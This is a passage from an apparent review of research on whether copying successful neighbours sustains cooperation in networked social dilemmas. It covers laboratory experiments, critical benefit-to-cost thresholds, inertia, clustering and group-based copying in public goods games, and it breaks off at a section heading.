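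The estimate of 7 points relies on one set of recorded responses and assumes that people would respond the same way on other networks. That assumption may be wrong if people also adjust to the stakes, and there is some evidence that they do.

### Were the earlier games too unfavourable?

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued that most earlier experimenters had tested networks under conditions where the theory predicts cooperation will fail. Under death-birth updating on a large network, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is greater than the number of neighbours, d. The students in Germany played with a ratio of 3 and had four neighbours each. Rand and colleagues list five other experiments in which the ratio, or its equivalent in games that do not reduce to a benefit and a cost, was also no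 higher than the number of neighbours. In several of those five, participants could not see what their neighbours earned, so they could not have copied the successful ones.

Rand and colleagues first had 109 people play 50 rounds on a ring in a laboratory at Yale University, in sessions of about eight. Each person had two neighbours, and b/c was 6. Some sessions kept everyone in place, and others reshuffled the ring before every round. Cooperation stayed high in the fixed networks and declined in the reshuffled ones.

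In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played for 15 rounds in sessions of about 24. Players had 2, 4 or 6 neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, 4 or 6. The ratio was higher than the number of neighbours in three of the nine combinations. Cooperation settled at a stable level in the second half of the game in those three, but kept falling in the other six. Sessions where the ratio equalled the number of neighbours did no better than those where it was lower. When players changed places every round, none of the three favourable combinations sustained cooperation.

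The favourable networks also developed the clusters that the theory requires. Cooperators had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. People also switched at random less often. Cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the unfavourable networks. At the 5.1% rate, five neighbouring cooperators would all still be cooperating in the next round 77% of the time, compared with 19% at the rate that Traulsen and colleagues measured. Rand and colleagues suggest that the German students switched so often because they correctly judged their game unfavourable to cooperation. If so, the amount of random switching depends partly on the payoffs and is not a fixed feature of human behaviour.

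### Copying when earnings are visible

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested both the condition and the copying. In Brussels, 144 participants played 50 rounds on the same kind of four-by-four grid that Traulsen and colleagues had used, with b/c equal to 5. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and four saw only the choices. Hiding earnings should make no difference if people ignore them.

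Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within roughly ten rounds, whether or not players could see their neighbours' earnings. The distributions of individual cooperation rates and total earnings did not differ significantly between the two versions. But players' strategy changes depended more on their neighbours' earnings when they could see them. When neighbours had earned the same as the player, the player changed strategy about 29% of the time in both versions. When neighbours had earned 10 points more, the fitted model gives a 44% chance of changing if the player could see their earnings and 35% if not. The small rise when earnings were hidden is probably because players who lag far behind have usually earned little, which they can tell without seeing anyone else's earnings.

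People therefore copied success when they could see it. They mostly copied defection, because defectors earned significantly more. In a separate analysis of individual choices, Grujić and Lenaerts found that showing earnings made cooperation less likely. That analysis treated some 7,200 decisions as independent observations, although they came from only 144 people, so the effect looks more certain than it is. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that a large gap in earnings may have provoked an emotional reaction, which would produce the same pattern as copying.

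The same data also fit conditional cooperation. Grujić and Lenaerts modelled a player's chance of cooperating as 21.5%, plus 2.7 points for each cooperating neighbour, plus 35.2 points if the player had just cooperated, minus 3.8 points if the player could see earnings. On a grid with four neighbours, cooperation in this model would settle at 40% without information on earnings and 33% with it. A reader could conclude that players count cooperators or that they copy success, depending on whether the reader saw only this formula or only the link with payoff differences. Grujić and Lenaerts say the two behaviours are hard to tell apart because defectors also earn a lot in a neighbourhood with many cooperators.

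### Whether the condition was met

Grujić and Lenaerts chose b/c = 5 to exceed the four neighbours each player had on their grid, so they expected cooperation of between 45% and 60%. When it stayed between 30% and 40%, they concluded that the criterion proposed by Rand and colleagues may need revising. But that criterion, b/c > d, holds only for very large networks. For 16 players with four neighbours each, Allen and colleagues' exact formula for death-birth updating gives a critical ratio of 14/2, or 7. A ratio of 5 is below this threshold, so the theory predicts the decline in cooperation.

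The table applies the same formula to the other experiments. For games that do not reduce to a benefit and a cost, it shows an equivalent ratio.

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours (d) | b/c | Critical b/c | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | declined |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | about 8 | 2 | 6 | about 3 | stable |
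| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 10.9 | declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | declined |

Only the grid in Aragón goes against the theory, but it is a serious exception because it was by far the largest. Rand and colleagues reply that each network was run only once, which gives two independent observations, and that teenagers may have experimented more than older participants. The first point is fair, but 625 people on one grid form many separate neighbourhoods, and the decline in cooperation was clear. The second is a guess that cannot be tested with data from pupils alone. The pupils may instead have ignored payoffs, as their choices suggest.

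Agreement between b/c > d and the other results is weaker support for copying than it appears. The condition assumes that players revise their strategies one at a time and that payoffs have only a slight influence (weak selection). In all these experiments, everybody chose at once, which on Grafen and Archetti's analysis removes the advantage of competing with players two steps away. Traulsen and colleagues also judged that payoffs influenced their students so strongly that weak-selection results would not always apply. The condition may therefore work in the laboratory for another reason.

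Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they are no worse off than if everybody defected. A cooperator pays c for each of its d neighbours and receives b from each one who cooperates, so a single cooperating neighbour is enough to repay everything it spends if b/c is greater than d. People following this rule would keep cooperating under exactly this condition, without looking at anyone else's earnings or at what people two steps away do. They are conditional cooperators, and how much defection they tolerate depends on the stakes.

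To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to show some people their neighbours' earnings and hide them from others, on a network where the ratio is well above the critical value. If copying sustains cooperation there, cooperation should collapse when earnings are hidden. Rand and colleagues always showed earnings, and Grujić and Lenaerts varied whether people saw them only below the critical ratio.

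### Learning from one's own earnings

Even conditional cooperation is disputed. In most experiments people see both what others did and what they themselves earned, so cooperation may decline because disappointed altruists retaliate against free riders or because confused players learn that defection earns more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in a repeated public goods game with 616 people in Switzerland, and concluded that learning from one's own payoffs mattered more.

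*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) gives a similar account of the network experiments. Of the update rules it compares, only reinforcement learning reproduced all the experimental outcomes. Under this rule, players repeat choices that satisfied them, avoid choices that disappointed them, and ignore what their neighbours earn. This is the opposite extreme from death-birth updating, where a player's own payoff has no influence, and it leaves no room for second-order competition either.

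### Why seeing others' success can reduce cooperation

People differ in what they want to know about others, and van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) used this in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* to test whether copying success is good for groups. In the first part of their experiment, 200 people in Groningen, mostly students, played several kinds of game in groups of five. Before each decision they could pay a small fee to see up to four pieces of information about their group. Almost 87% of requests were for either the last choices of all four others or the choices and earnings of two of them. Of the 145 people who asked for information in each of the three social games, 69 consistently looked mainly at choices and 23 mainly at success.

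A month later, the researchers put 160 of the same people into new groups, sorted by what they had looked at, to play a 20-round social dilemma. The 16 groups who looked at how common each choice was cooperated considerably more than the 8 groups who looked at success, and mixed groups were in between. The first two kinds of group started out about equally generous, with 36% and 35% cooperating in the opening round, so the gap came from their responses. People who saw that others had earned more with the opposite choice tended to switch to it, and in a dilemma the choice that earns more is usually defection. Simulations with simplified versions of the two observed responses reproduced the gap.

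Similarly, in public goods experiments, information about other members of the group never raised cooperation and usually lowered it. Cooperation was lowest when people could see how successful members behaved. Even though these members cooperated less, people preferred copying them to copying common behaviour.

These findings roughly match the models' predictions, although they seem to contradict the case for copying. In a group of five, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, and on such a network no benefit is large enough for copying to favour altruism. The experiments therefore test the well-mixed baseline.

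Within a small team or a single household of five, showing people each other's earnings is likely to spread free riding. The models predict a benefit from publicising who is doing well only where each person's circle is small, stable and different from other people's. Rand and colleagues found that cooperation held up in such conditions, and Li, Jusup and colleagues confirmed this in 2018, as Grujić and Lenaerts note.

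### Status-quo bias inside and outside the laboratory

There is good evidence that people stick with what they already have. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people questionnaires about choices such as how to invest an inheritance. In one version all the options were new, and in another the money was already invested in one of them. People picked an option more often when it was the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found this pattern in real decisions, including university employees' choices of health plan.

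Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some with a very reliable supply and others with frequent power cuts. The customers ranked several combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred what they already had, and fewer than 6% of either group preferred the other group's combination. Kahneman and colleagues attribute such results largely to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, which makes the drawbacks of a change look larger than its advantages.

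This research supports the assumption that people are reluctant to change, but the situations differ from a repeated social dilemma. An investor or an electricity customer chooses alone among options that stay the same, whereas the value of a player's strategy changes whenever a neighbour switches. Status-quo bias does not favour any particular strategy, so it should make defectors as reluctant to switch as cooperators. Loss aversion might even push cooperators to switch, since those exploited by defectors lose money by continuing to cooperate.

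Evidence from social dilemmas is mixed. van den Berg and colleagues found that people tended not to change their behaviour when the opposite choice had earned only slightly more, which is what a switching cost would produce. People also asked for information before only about 36% of their decisions. When they did not, they repeated their previous choice 63% of the time if they had cooperated and 84% of the time if they had defected. Someone who always behaved this way, without ever looking at others, would in the long run cooperate about 30% of the time. This is close to where cooperation settled in Aragón and to the 28% that Mittal and colleagues calculate for people without any social influence.

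The German students' behaviour is partial evidence against inertia, because they changed strategy about a quarter of the time even when all their neighbours were using the same strategy as they were. In both experiments, defectors were more reluctant to change than cooperators, whereas most simulations that favour inertia give both the same reluctance.

It is also unclear how much of this is reluctance to change strategy. A group in which some people like to cooperate and others like to defect will show the same statistics as a group of identical people who are slow to change, because in both cases the last choice predicts the next one. Either could explain why a previous act of cooperation raised the chance of cooperating by 35 points in the study by Grujić and Lenaerts. If the payoffs change, however, people who are merely slow will eventually adjust, while people who prefer their strategy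 will keep it.

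## Whether group projects change the answer

In the donation game, each act of help goes to one neighbour. Much real cooperation happens in group projects, such as tending a shared garden or writing a report with colleagues, where everyone in the group benefits whether or not they did any of the work. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that weighing one's own success, which hinders cooperation in the donation game, can promote it in such projects. On networks with very little clustering, where a player's neighbours are seldom neighbours of each other, putting more weight on one's own success lowers the threshold for cooperation, and so does consulting fewer neighbours. If this held for altruism in general, defenders of inertia would have an exact result under weak selection as well as their simulations.

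### How a group project works on a network

In the public goods game, each of n players chooses whether to pay c into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by r and split equally among all n players. If x players contribute, a defector earns rxc/n and a cooperator earns c less.

In a group of five with r = 4 and c = 1, a contribution of 1 grows to 4 and gives each member 0.8, including the contributor. Contributing leaves a player 0.2 worse off and gives the other four members 0.8 each. If everyone contributes, they all earn 3, and if nobody does, they earn nothing. The game is a social dilemma only while r lies between 1 and the group size n. Below 1, the group gets back less than it puts in. Above n, players gain from their own contributions, so contributing is no longer a sacrifice.

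On a network, each player hosts a project with all its neighbours and joins the projects they host, so a player with d neighbours takes part in d + 1 projects. If everyone has d neighbours, each project has n = d + 1 members. Cooperators contribute to all their projects, and defectors contribute to none. A player's payoff is the average of its payoffs from these projects.

On the square grid, Ada takes part in five projects of five people. Her own project includes her four neighbours. Her neighbour Eva's project includes Eva's three other neighbours, whom Ada would never meet in the donation game. If everyone cooperates, 20% of what Ada receives comes from her own contributions, 32% from her four neighbours and 48% from players two steps away.

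Group projects therefore send much of a cooperator's help to its second-order neighbours, who are its rivals under death-birth updating. According to the formula of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, selection under death-birth updating favours cooperation on a very large square grid if r exceeds 25/7, or about 3.57. At that point, a contribution of 1 leaves the contributor 0.29 poorer, while the other four members gain 2.86 between them, ten times as much. In the donation game on the same grid, the recipient has to gain only four times what the donor gives up.

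### Why clustering matters in groups

The clustering coefficient g is the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked to each other. It affects the threshold in group projects, but not in the donation game on a regular network. If Ada's neighbours are linked to one another, they meet in each other's projects, and less of her help goes to players she has no link with.

In a very large population under death-birth, the formula can be rewritten in terms of what others gain. Selection favours cooperation if the total gain to the other members, divided by the contributor's loss after receiving its own share, exceeds

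d(d + 1) / (2 + (d − 1)g).

With four neighbours and no clustering, this is 10, and it falls towards 4 as g approaches 1. So group projects are hardly more demanding than the donation game in a tightly clustered network.

Clustering helps altruism only if players compare their neighbours with one another, as they do under death-birth updating. With 100 players who have four neighbours each, the critical multiplication factor under that rule is 3.77 on a ten-by-ten grid, where the clustering coefficient g is 0. It falls to 3.06 on a ring where each player is linked to the two nearest players on each side, which gives a g of 0.5. Under pairwise comparison, the critical factor is 5.21 on both networks.

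Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, found the same pattern on irregular networks. They generated small-world networks of 100 players and varied how many links ran to random distant players. Networks with fewer random links were more clustered and had a lower threshold, but the threshold fell notably only under death-birth. They explain that in group projects players interact with people two steps away, who are also their rivals under death-birth but not under pairwise comparison.

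Wang, Zhou and colleagues' simulations of irregular networks fit this account. When players consulted all their neighbours, small-world networks, which are more clustered, supported group cooperation better than Barabási–Albert networks. When players consulted one neighbour and gave their own success equal weight, the threshold was higher on small-world networks than on Barabási–Albert networks.

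### The exception on networks with little clustering

Wang, Zhou and colleagues derived their exception for networks that look the same from every player's position. They found a critical clustering coefficient,

g* = (d² + d + 2 − 2N) / ((N − 1)(d − 1)).

Above g*, the conclusions from the donation game hold, and cooperation does best when players ignore their own success. Below g*, those conclusions reverse. Consulting fewer neighbours made cooperation harder in simulations with g = 0.5 and easier in simulations with g = 0. The proposed explanation is that defectors on a network with few triangles can exploit cooperators through group projects even when the cooperators form a cluster, so a cooperator has more to gain by keeping its strategy than by competing to be copied.

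The formulas could also be used to check how often a network falls below g* and whether the game is still a social dilemma when it does, but the paper does not make these checks.

If the number of neighbours d stays fixed while the population size N grows, the critical value g* approaches −2/(d − 1). A clustering coefficient cannot be negative, so the exception, a network whose clustering coefficient is below g*, cannot occur in a large enough population. It can occur only if d² + d + 2 is greater than 2N, which requires at least 14 neighbours each in a population of 100, 45 in a population of 1,000 and 141 in a population of 10,000.

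Even then, the network must have unusually few triangles. Two players picked at random are neighbours with probability d/(N − 1), and g* is always below this value unless everyone is linked to everyone else. The exception therefore requires two neighbours of the same player to be less likely to be linked than two random players. With 100 players and 15 neighbours each, two random players are linked 15% of the time, but g* is only 3%. Friends of the same person usually know each other more often than chance would predict, so the exception is unlikely in human social networks.

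**Whether the game is still a dilemma.** The condition for cooperation again combines a first-order and a second-order contest, as it did in the donation game. With c = 1, the formula splits into these two scores for a cooperator:

- First-order contest: r(N − n)/n − (N − 1)
- Second-order contest: r[((d − 1)g + d + 3)N − 2n²]/n² − (N − 2)

Selection favours cooperation if 2θ times the first-order score plus Q times the second-order score is positive, where θ is the personal weight and Q, as before, is the weight of second-order competition. The first-order score is positive only if

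r > n(N − 1)/(N − n),

and the right-hand side is always greater than the group size n. In any social dilemma, where r is below n, a cooperator therefore loses the first-order contest, whatever the clustering. If it wins the second-order contest, players who ignore their own success already favour cooperation, and a personal weight only adds a contest that cooperators lose. If it loses the second-order contest too, no mixture of the two can favour cooperation. So a personal weight never rescues cooperation in a social dilemma on these networks.

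The table shows critical multiplication factors for 100 players who consult all their neighbours.

| Neighbours (d) | Clustering (g) | Group size | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 5.99 | 6.89 | 7.45 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 16 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| 15 | 0 | 16 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 30 | 0 | 31 | 68.3 | 50.3 | 44.5 |

The exception appears in the last two rows, where the threshold falls as the personal weight rises. With 30 neighbours the fall is large, but every threshold in those rows is higher than the group size. Where the exception occurs, every positive threshold is at least n(N − 1)/(N − n), and at that level contributors get back at least what they put in.

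Selection can favour defectors even when contributing is profitable, because copying depends on who earns more. With 16 members and r = 17, a contribution of 1 returns 1.06 to the contributor, but it also gives 1.06 to each of the other members, who gave up nothing for it. The contributor can therefore raise its own payoff and still earn less than its neighbours. In a small population with large groups, this disadvantage is big enough to keep the threshold for r well above n.

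The result of Wang, Zhou and colleagues is mathematically correct. It shows that reluctance to change strategy can help people keep up a habit that benefits them as well as everyone else. This is useful because such habits can die out if people copy whoever earns most, but it does not show that reluctance protects altruism.

### Networks with hubs

The argument above assumes that all players occupy equivalent positions. Wang and Su derived thresholds for any network, including ones with hubs, and concluded that group projects can support cooperation on almost all of them. On a star, for example, selection under death-birth never favours cooperation in the donation game, but it does in group projects if r is above 4. In a very large star, the same threshold applies under all the update rules they study.

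Wang and Su explain that, as in the donation game, only competition among the leaves matters under death-birth updating. Each leaf belongs to two projects: its own, shared only with the hub, and the hub's, which includes everyone. A cooperating leaf pays 2c and gets rc/2 back from its own project. Its contribution to the hub's project benefits all leaves equally, so that return cancels out of the comparison. A cooperating leaf therefore does better than a defecting one if rc/2 > 2c, or r > 4.

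This is also the point at which a leaf in a large star starts to profit from its own contributions, so a leaf that cooperates above the threshold gives nothing up. Wang and Su call this "self-reciprocity", in which small groups return a large part of a player's contribution to that player. A finite threshold on almost every network is weaker evidence for altruism than it sounds, because raising r in a public goods game eventually makes contributing profitable. In the donation game, a cooperator always loses c, however large b is.

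Other networks with hubs do support real sacrifice. The table compares the thresholds Wang and Su found with the value of r at which a leaf breaks even by contributing, which follows from the sizes of its groups. All values are for networks with very many leaves. In a "ceiling fan", the leaves are linked in pairs, and every leaf is also linked to one hub.

| Network | Leaf breaks even at r = | Threshold, death-birth | Threshold, pairwise comparison |
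|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two stars joined at the hubs | 4 | 1.82 | 2.67 |
| Many stars, all hubs joined | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Ceiling fan | 4.5 | 3.38 | 5.25 |

On joined stars, selection favours cooperation even when leaves lose by contributing, and this holds under pairwise comparison too. Players who give their own success as much weight as a neighbour's can therefore sustain some altruism in group projects, which never happens on a regular network. Joined stars allow this partly because nearly all of a hub's projects consist of the hub and one leaf, so the hub breaks even at r = 2 and the leaves then copy it. The thresholds for joined stars stay at or above 2 under pairwise comparison but fall below 2 under death-birth, so that even the hubs make a sacrifice.

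Death-birth does better than pairwise comparison on three of these networks and equally well on the star. Counting one's own success doesn't help on any of them.

On Wang and Su's randomly generated networks, the threshold rose with the average number of neighbours, as in the donation game. Making degrees more unequal helped cooperation slightly up to a moderate level of inequality, then hindered it. Wang and Su point out that changing the inequality of degrees can also change the clustering, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

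### Inertia on a square grid

Wang and Szolnoki studied inertia in group projects by multiplying a revising player's own fitness by e^τ, where τ is the amount of inertia. When τ = 0, the rule is ordinary imitation. When τ is very negative, a player's own fitness stops mattering and the rule becomes death-birth updating. As τ grows, players rarely switch, and the threshold for cooperation approaches that of birth-death updating. The process itself does not become birth-death, because players still revise at random.

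Their results for very large square grids show how much the threshold rises between these limits. The larger groups come from counting more distant players as neighbours.

| Group size | Death-birth | Imitation | Very strong inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 3.95 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.79 | 6.23 | 9 |
| 13 | 8.45 | 8.89 | 13 |
| 25 | 16.03 | 16.48 | 25 |

In a very large population, the threshold under strong inertia equals the group size, so inertia can eliminate the entire range of r in which altruism could spread. Moderate inertia eliminates less. With groups of five, altruism can spread under death-birth updating when r is between 3.57 and 5, and imitation keeps about three quarters of that range.

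Wang and Szolnoki concluded that inertia always hinders cooperation in spatial public goods games under weak selection. Strictly, they overlooked an exception found by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. When players consult all their neighbours, the two papers' formulas are the same, with θ = e^τ/(d + e^τ), so inertia lowers the threshold if clustering is below g*. Wang and Szolnoki's conclusion still holds wherever the game is a social dilemma, which is the case that matters for altruism.

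Simulations using the one-half test agreed with the formula on a grid of 400 players in groups of five, where the predicted thresholds were 3.68, 4.00, 4.66 and 4.98 for τ of −2, 0, 2 and 4. These values of τ correspond to a personal weight θ of about 0.03, 0.2, 0.65 and 0.93.

Altruism spread over a narrower range of r in small populations. On a grid of 25 players, the thresholds for the same four values of τ were 4.67, 5.00, 5.65 and 5.94. Plain imitation already required r to equal the group size, so any added inertia raised the threshold beyond the range of social dilemmas.

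To explain why inertia harms cooperation, Wang and Szolnoki compared snapshots of a grid of 10,000 players with r = 4. After 100 rounds, players with little inertia (τ = −2) had formed large, separate areas of cooperators and defectors. With strong inertia (τ = 4), cooperators and defectors were still scattered in small groups, with long borders along which defectors could exploit cooperators. Wang and Szolnoki concluded that inertia slows the formation of the clusters that protect cooperators.

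Slower clustering cannot be the whole explanation. When payoffs hardly matter, a player with τ = −2 switches to a neighbour's strategy about 14 times as often as one with τ = 4, so players with strong inertia copy only about as much in 100 rounds as players with τ = −2 do in seven. Given more time, they would form similar clusters. The threshold rises because, as in the donation game, a player's own payoff enters the comparison.

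The result for pairwise comparison supports this reading. Wang and Szolnoki added the same inertia to that rule, which already rules out altruism, and found that the threshold stayed at n(N − 1)/(N − n) for every τ. With groups of five, that is 6 on a grid of 25 players and 5.05 on a grid of 400. Inertia slows copying here too, but the only competition is first-order, so changing its weight cannot change which strategy is favoured.

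### Consulting people from different groups

Many groups have no host. A person may belong to a family, a sports team and a committee, each with its own members and common project. Lin and colleagues model such a population as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two people. In the simplest case, each person belongs to k groups of m members.

A player who revises its strategy samples s of its groups and consults q members of each. Here s counts groups, so the number of people consulted is s × q. The player then copies one of them in proportion to fitness and ignores its own payoff. Lin and colleagues found that, for a given network, s and q affect the threshold only through what they call information diversity, the chance that two of the people consulted come from different groups:

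(sq − q)/(sq − 1).

Once the player has picked one of the sq people it consults, sq − 1 others remain, and sq − q of them come from other groups, so the chance is (sq − q)/(sq − 1). If the player also counts itself, the chance falls to (sq − q)/(sq + 1).

In a large population, selection favours contributing to a public good if r is greater than

m(k − 1)/k + m/(kη), where η = 1 + k(m − 1)/[(1/D − 1)(k − 1)(m − 1) + 1]

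and D is the information diversity. Suppose everyone belongs to k = 6 groups of m = 4 and consults one person in each of two groups. Without self-consultation, D is 1. The fraction in η is then 18/1, so η is 19 and the threshold is 3.33 + 4/114, or about 3.37. If players also consult themselves, D falls to 1/3. The fraction becomes 18/31, η falls to 1.58, and the threshold rises to about 3.76.

The table gives the thresholds for other ways of consulting people in the same population.

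| People consulted | D, self ignored | Threshold | D, self counted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from one group | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| One from each of two groups | 1 | 3.37 | 1/3 | 3.76 |
| Two from each of two groups | 2/3 | 3.55 | 2/5 | 3.71 |
| One from each of six groups | 1 | 3.37 | 5/7 | 3.52 |
| All 18 | 15/17 | 3.43 | 15/19 | 3.48 |

A player who ignores its own success needs to consult only two people, provided they come from different groups. Consulting all 18 gives a slightly worse result because some of them belong to the same group. When players do consider their own success, consulting more people helps, as it does in the donation game.

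These results follow from the same distinction between first-order and second-order competition. Two people from the same group are direct neighbours and receive the same share of their common project, so one who did not contribute has the advantage over one who did. Two people from different groups are normally two steps apart. Each receives help that the other does not, so a cooperator surrounded by cooperators can do better. Information diversity therefore measures how much of the competition is between people two steps apart.

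As the first row of the table shows, if both people consulted belong to one group, or if the player compares itself with just one other person, the threshold is 4. This equals the group size, so no altruism can spread. Even the most favourable arrangement leaves a narrow range. At r = 3.37, contributors recover 84% of what they put in, so the altruism that spreads requires little sacrifice. Belonging to fewer groups widens the range. With two groups of four and one person consulted in each, the threshold is 2.29.

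Lin and colleagues also proved that higher information diversity makes cooperation easier in every social dilemma their model covers, including games in which a project succeeds only if enough people contribute. In simulations, the same pattern held under somewhat stronger selection (an intensity of 0.1) and on two networks built from real data, one of US Senate committees and one of classes of drugs. On a network whose groups varied in size, the threshold for cooperation was 11.6% lower when players consulted two people in each of two groups than when they consulted two people in one group.

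The thresholds come from an extension of pair approximation, so they are less reliable where the same people meet in several groups. The proof of the ordering also assumes that everyone belongs to the same number of groups and that all groups are the same size.

### Copying successful groups

In all these models, players look at the success of individuals. But it is often easier to see how well a whole group is doing, and a person may copy the habits of a successful team without knowing what each member earns. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, compared five ways of copying in which a player first chooses one of its groups and then a member of it. The threshold was lowest when players chose a group by its success and then copied a random member. Always copying the best individual in the best group worked less well. Overlaps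 between groups also helped cooperation, which fits the effect of clustering in hosted projects.

A small example shows why copying at random within a successful group can help. Suppose Eva, a defector, belongs to two groups of four, with r = 3 and c = 1. In one group, the other three members all contribute. They earn 1.25 each and Eva earns 2.25, so the group's average is 1.5. In the other group, only one member contributes. That member loses 0.25, the three defectors, including Eva, earn 0.75 each, and the average is 0.5.

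Suppose Eva's choice depends only on these payoffs, she may pick herself, and δ is 0.1. If payoffs did not matter, she would pick a cooperator half the time. If she chooses a group at random and then a member by success, that chance falls to 48.1%, because defectors do best within each group. If she chooses the group by success and the member at random, it rises to 51.2%. Defectors still gain from being in a successful group, but they are no more likely to be copied than the cooperators in it. If she uses success at both stages, the chance is 49.4%.

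*When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) models players whose copying rules evolve along with their strategies. Each player either cooperates or defects, and follows one of three copying rules. The individual-biased rule picks a random group and copies a successful member, the group-biased rule picks a successful group and copies a random member, and the third rule favours success at both stages. A player who copies someone takes on both their strategy and their rule. Occasionally a player instead adopts a random combination of the two, so neither strategy disappears permanently. The paper tests whether cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run.

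In a large population where any two people share at most one group, the critical values of r are approximately as follows, where m is the group size and k is the number of groups per player.

| Copying rule | Critical r | With k = 6 and m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group-biased | mk/(k + m − 1) | 2.67 |
| Biased at both stages | mk(m + 1)/(k(m + 1) + m − 1) | 3.64 |
| Individual-biased | m | 4.00 |
| All three rules evolving together | as for both stages | 3.64 |

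The threshold for group-biased copying is well below the 3.37 that Lin and colleagues' model gives for the best way of copying individuals. This comparison matters because the individual-biased rule in the 2026 model is a weak baseline. A player using that rule looks inside a single group and includes itself, the arrangement with no information diversity.

Group-biased copying raises cooperation, and cooperators come to use it more often than the other rules because it makes them less likely to switch to defection. Defectors use it least. Wang, Yi and colleagues found this pattern on 2,979 artificial networks of 30 players and on 24 networks drawn from real data, such as joint publications, email and face-to-face contact. Group-biased copying also brought the threshold for r below the average group size on 99.69% of 12,082 small networks of 6 to 8 players, compared with 0.14% for the rule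 biased at both stages and 0.02% for the individual-biased rule.

Cooperators can remain a minority even when cooperation and group-biased copying support each other. In a network of history co-authors, with r equal to the average group size, cooperators who used group-biased copying made up 15.1% of the population, compared with 12.8% and 12.7% for cooperators with the other two rules. Cooperators therefore totalled about 41%, and most players defected. In a further set of 16,469 networks, those with more cooperation also had more group-biased copying, but r was 1.17 times the average group size, so contributors to a typical project got back more than they put in.

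This kind of copying does not support inertia. A player's own payoff is part of the average of every group it chooses between. If all groups are the same size, that payoff adds the same amount to each average, so it cannot influence the choice. The player may pick itself as the person to copy, but this is equally likely in every group and has the same effect as skipping a turn. Like death-birth updating, group-biased copying therefore does not depend on the player's own success. Once the player has chosen a group, how well each member has done does not affect whom it copies either.

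Group-biased copying can work only if players belong to more than one group. If the whole population forms a single group, players have no other group to compare it with, and a player copies a random member regardless of payoff. Wang, Yi and colleagues found that cooperation never prevails in such a population when the three rules evolve together. Connecting several such groups through one shared member, or through a group with one member from each, could restore cooperation. With r equal to the average group size, cooperation did best in groups of intermediate size, about seven members when a shared member connected them and five to nine when a shared group did.

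There is still little evidence on whether people copy successful groups. Wang, Yi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kido and Takezawa as evidence that such copying spreads cooperation. The experiment in Groningen cannot settle the question because its participants saw only members of their own group.

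## Whether it matters who is reluctant to change

Most of the exact results assume that all players give their own success the same weight. But people differ in how readily they change, and some have many more contacts than others. In earlier simulations with strong selection, a mixture of slow and fast revisers could help cooperators more than uniform inertia did. Xiaochen Wang, the lead author of the 2023 study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, examined such differences under weak selection in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026). In this model, each player i gives its own success a weight θ_i and consults s_i neighbours, and both values can differ between players.

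### A separate weight for every contest

When all players are alike, one weight applies to every first-order contest and another to every second-order contest. When they differ, each pair of players has its own weight. Apart from a common factor, the weights are:

- θ_i + θ_j for two linked players, i and j
- (1 − θ_i)(s_i − 1) / (s_i(d_i − 1)) for two players who share a neighbour i, where d_i is i's number of neighbours

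The weight for linked players i and j has two parts because i's payoff counts when i revises and j's counts when j revises. The weight for two players who share a neighbour depends only on that neighbour, because the neighbour decides which of them to copy.

Selection favours cooperation if the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's weight times its average payoff advantage is positive. The payoff advantage is how much more the cooperator in the pair earns than the defector, and it counts as zero whenever both have the same strategy. If everyone has the same θ and s on a regular network, this is the condition that Wang, Zhou and colleagues found.

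The weights also account for some players having more long-run influence than others. A player with many neighbours passes its strategy on more often, and one with a high θ keeps its strategy longer, so this influence is proportional to d_i/(1 − θ_i). A hub with four neighbours and θ = 0.8 has 20 times the influence of a player with one neighbour and θ = 0.

Who is reluctant hardly matters on a regular network where all players consult equally many neighbours, because the total weight of each kind of competition depends only on the average θ. It matters a great deal on a network with hubs, because each link contributes the θ of both its players. A hub's θ therefore adds to first-order competition once for each neighbour, and it also weakens second-order competition among those neighbours. Judging by these weights alone, hubs are the worst players to make reluctant.

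Xiaochen Wang found that hubs can nevertheless be the best players to make reluctant to change. On networks with very unequal degrees, cooperation did best when well-connected players both weighed their own success more and consulted more neighbours. There was no such advantage on networks where all players had similar numbers of neighbours. Raising only the hubs' θ first made cooperation harder, then easier. If the hubs' θ was high enough, cooperation could be easier than when the hubs ignored their own success.

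### Two joined stars

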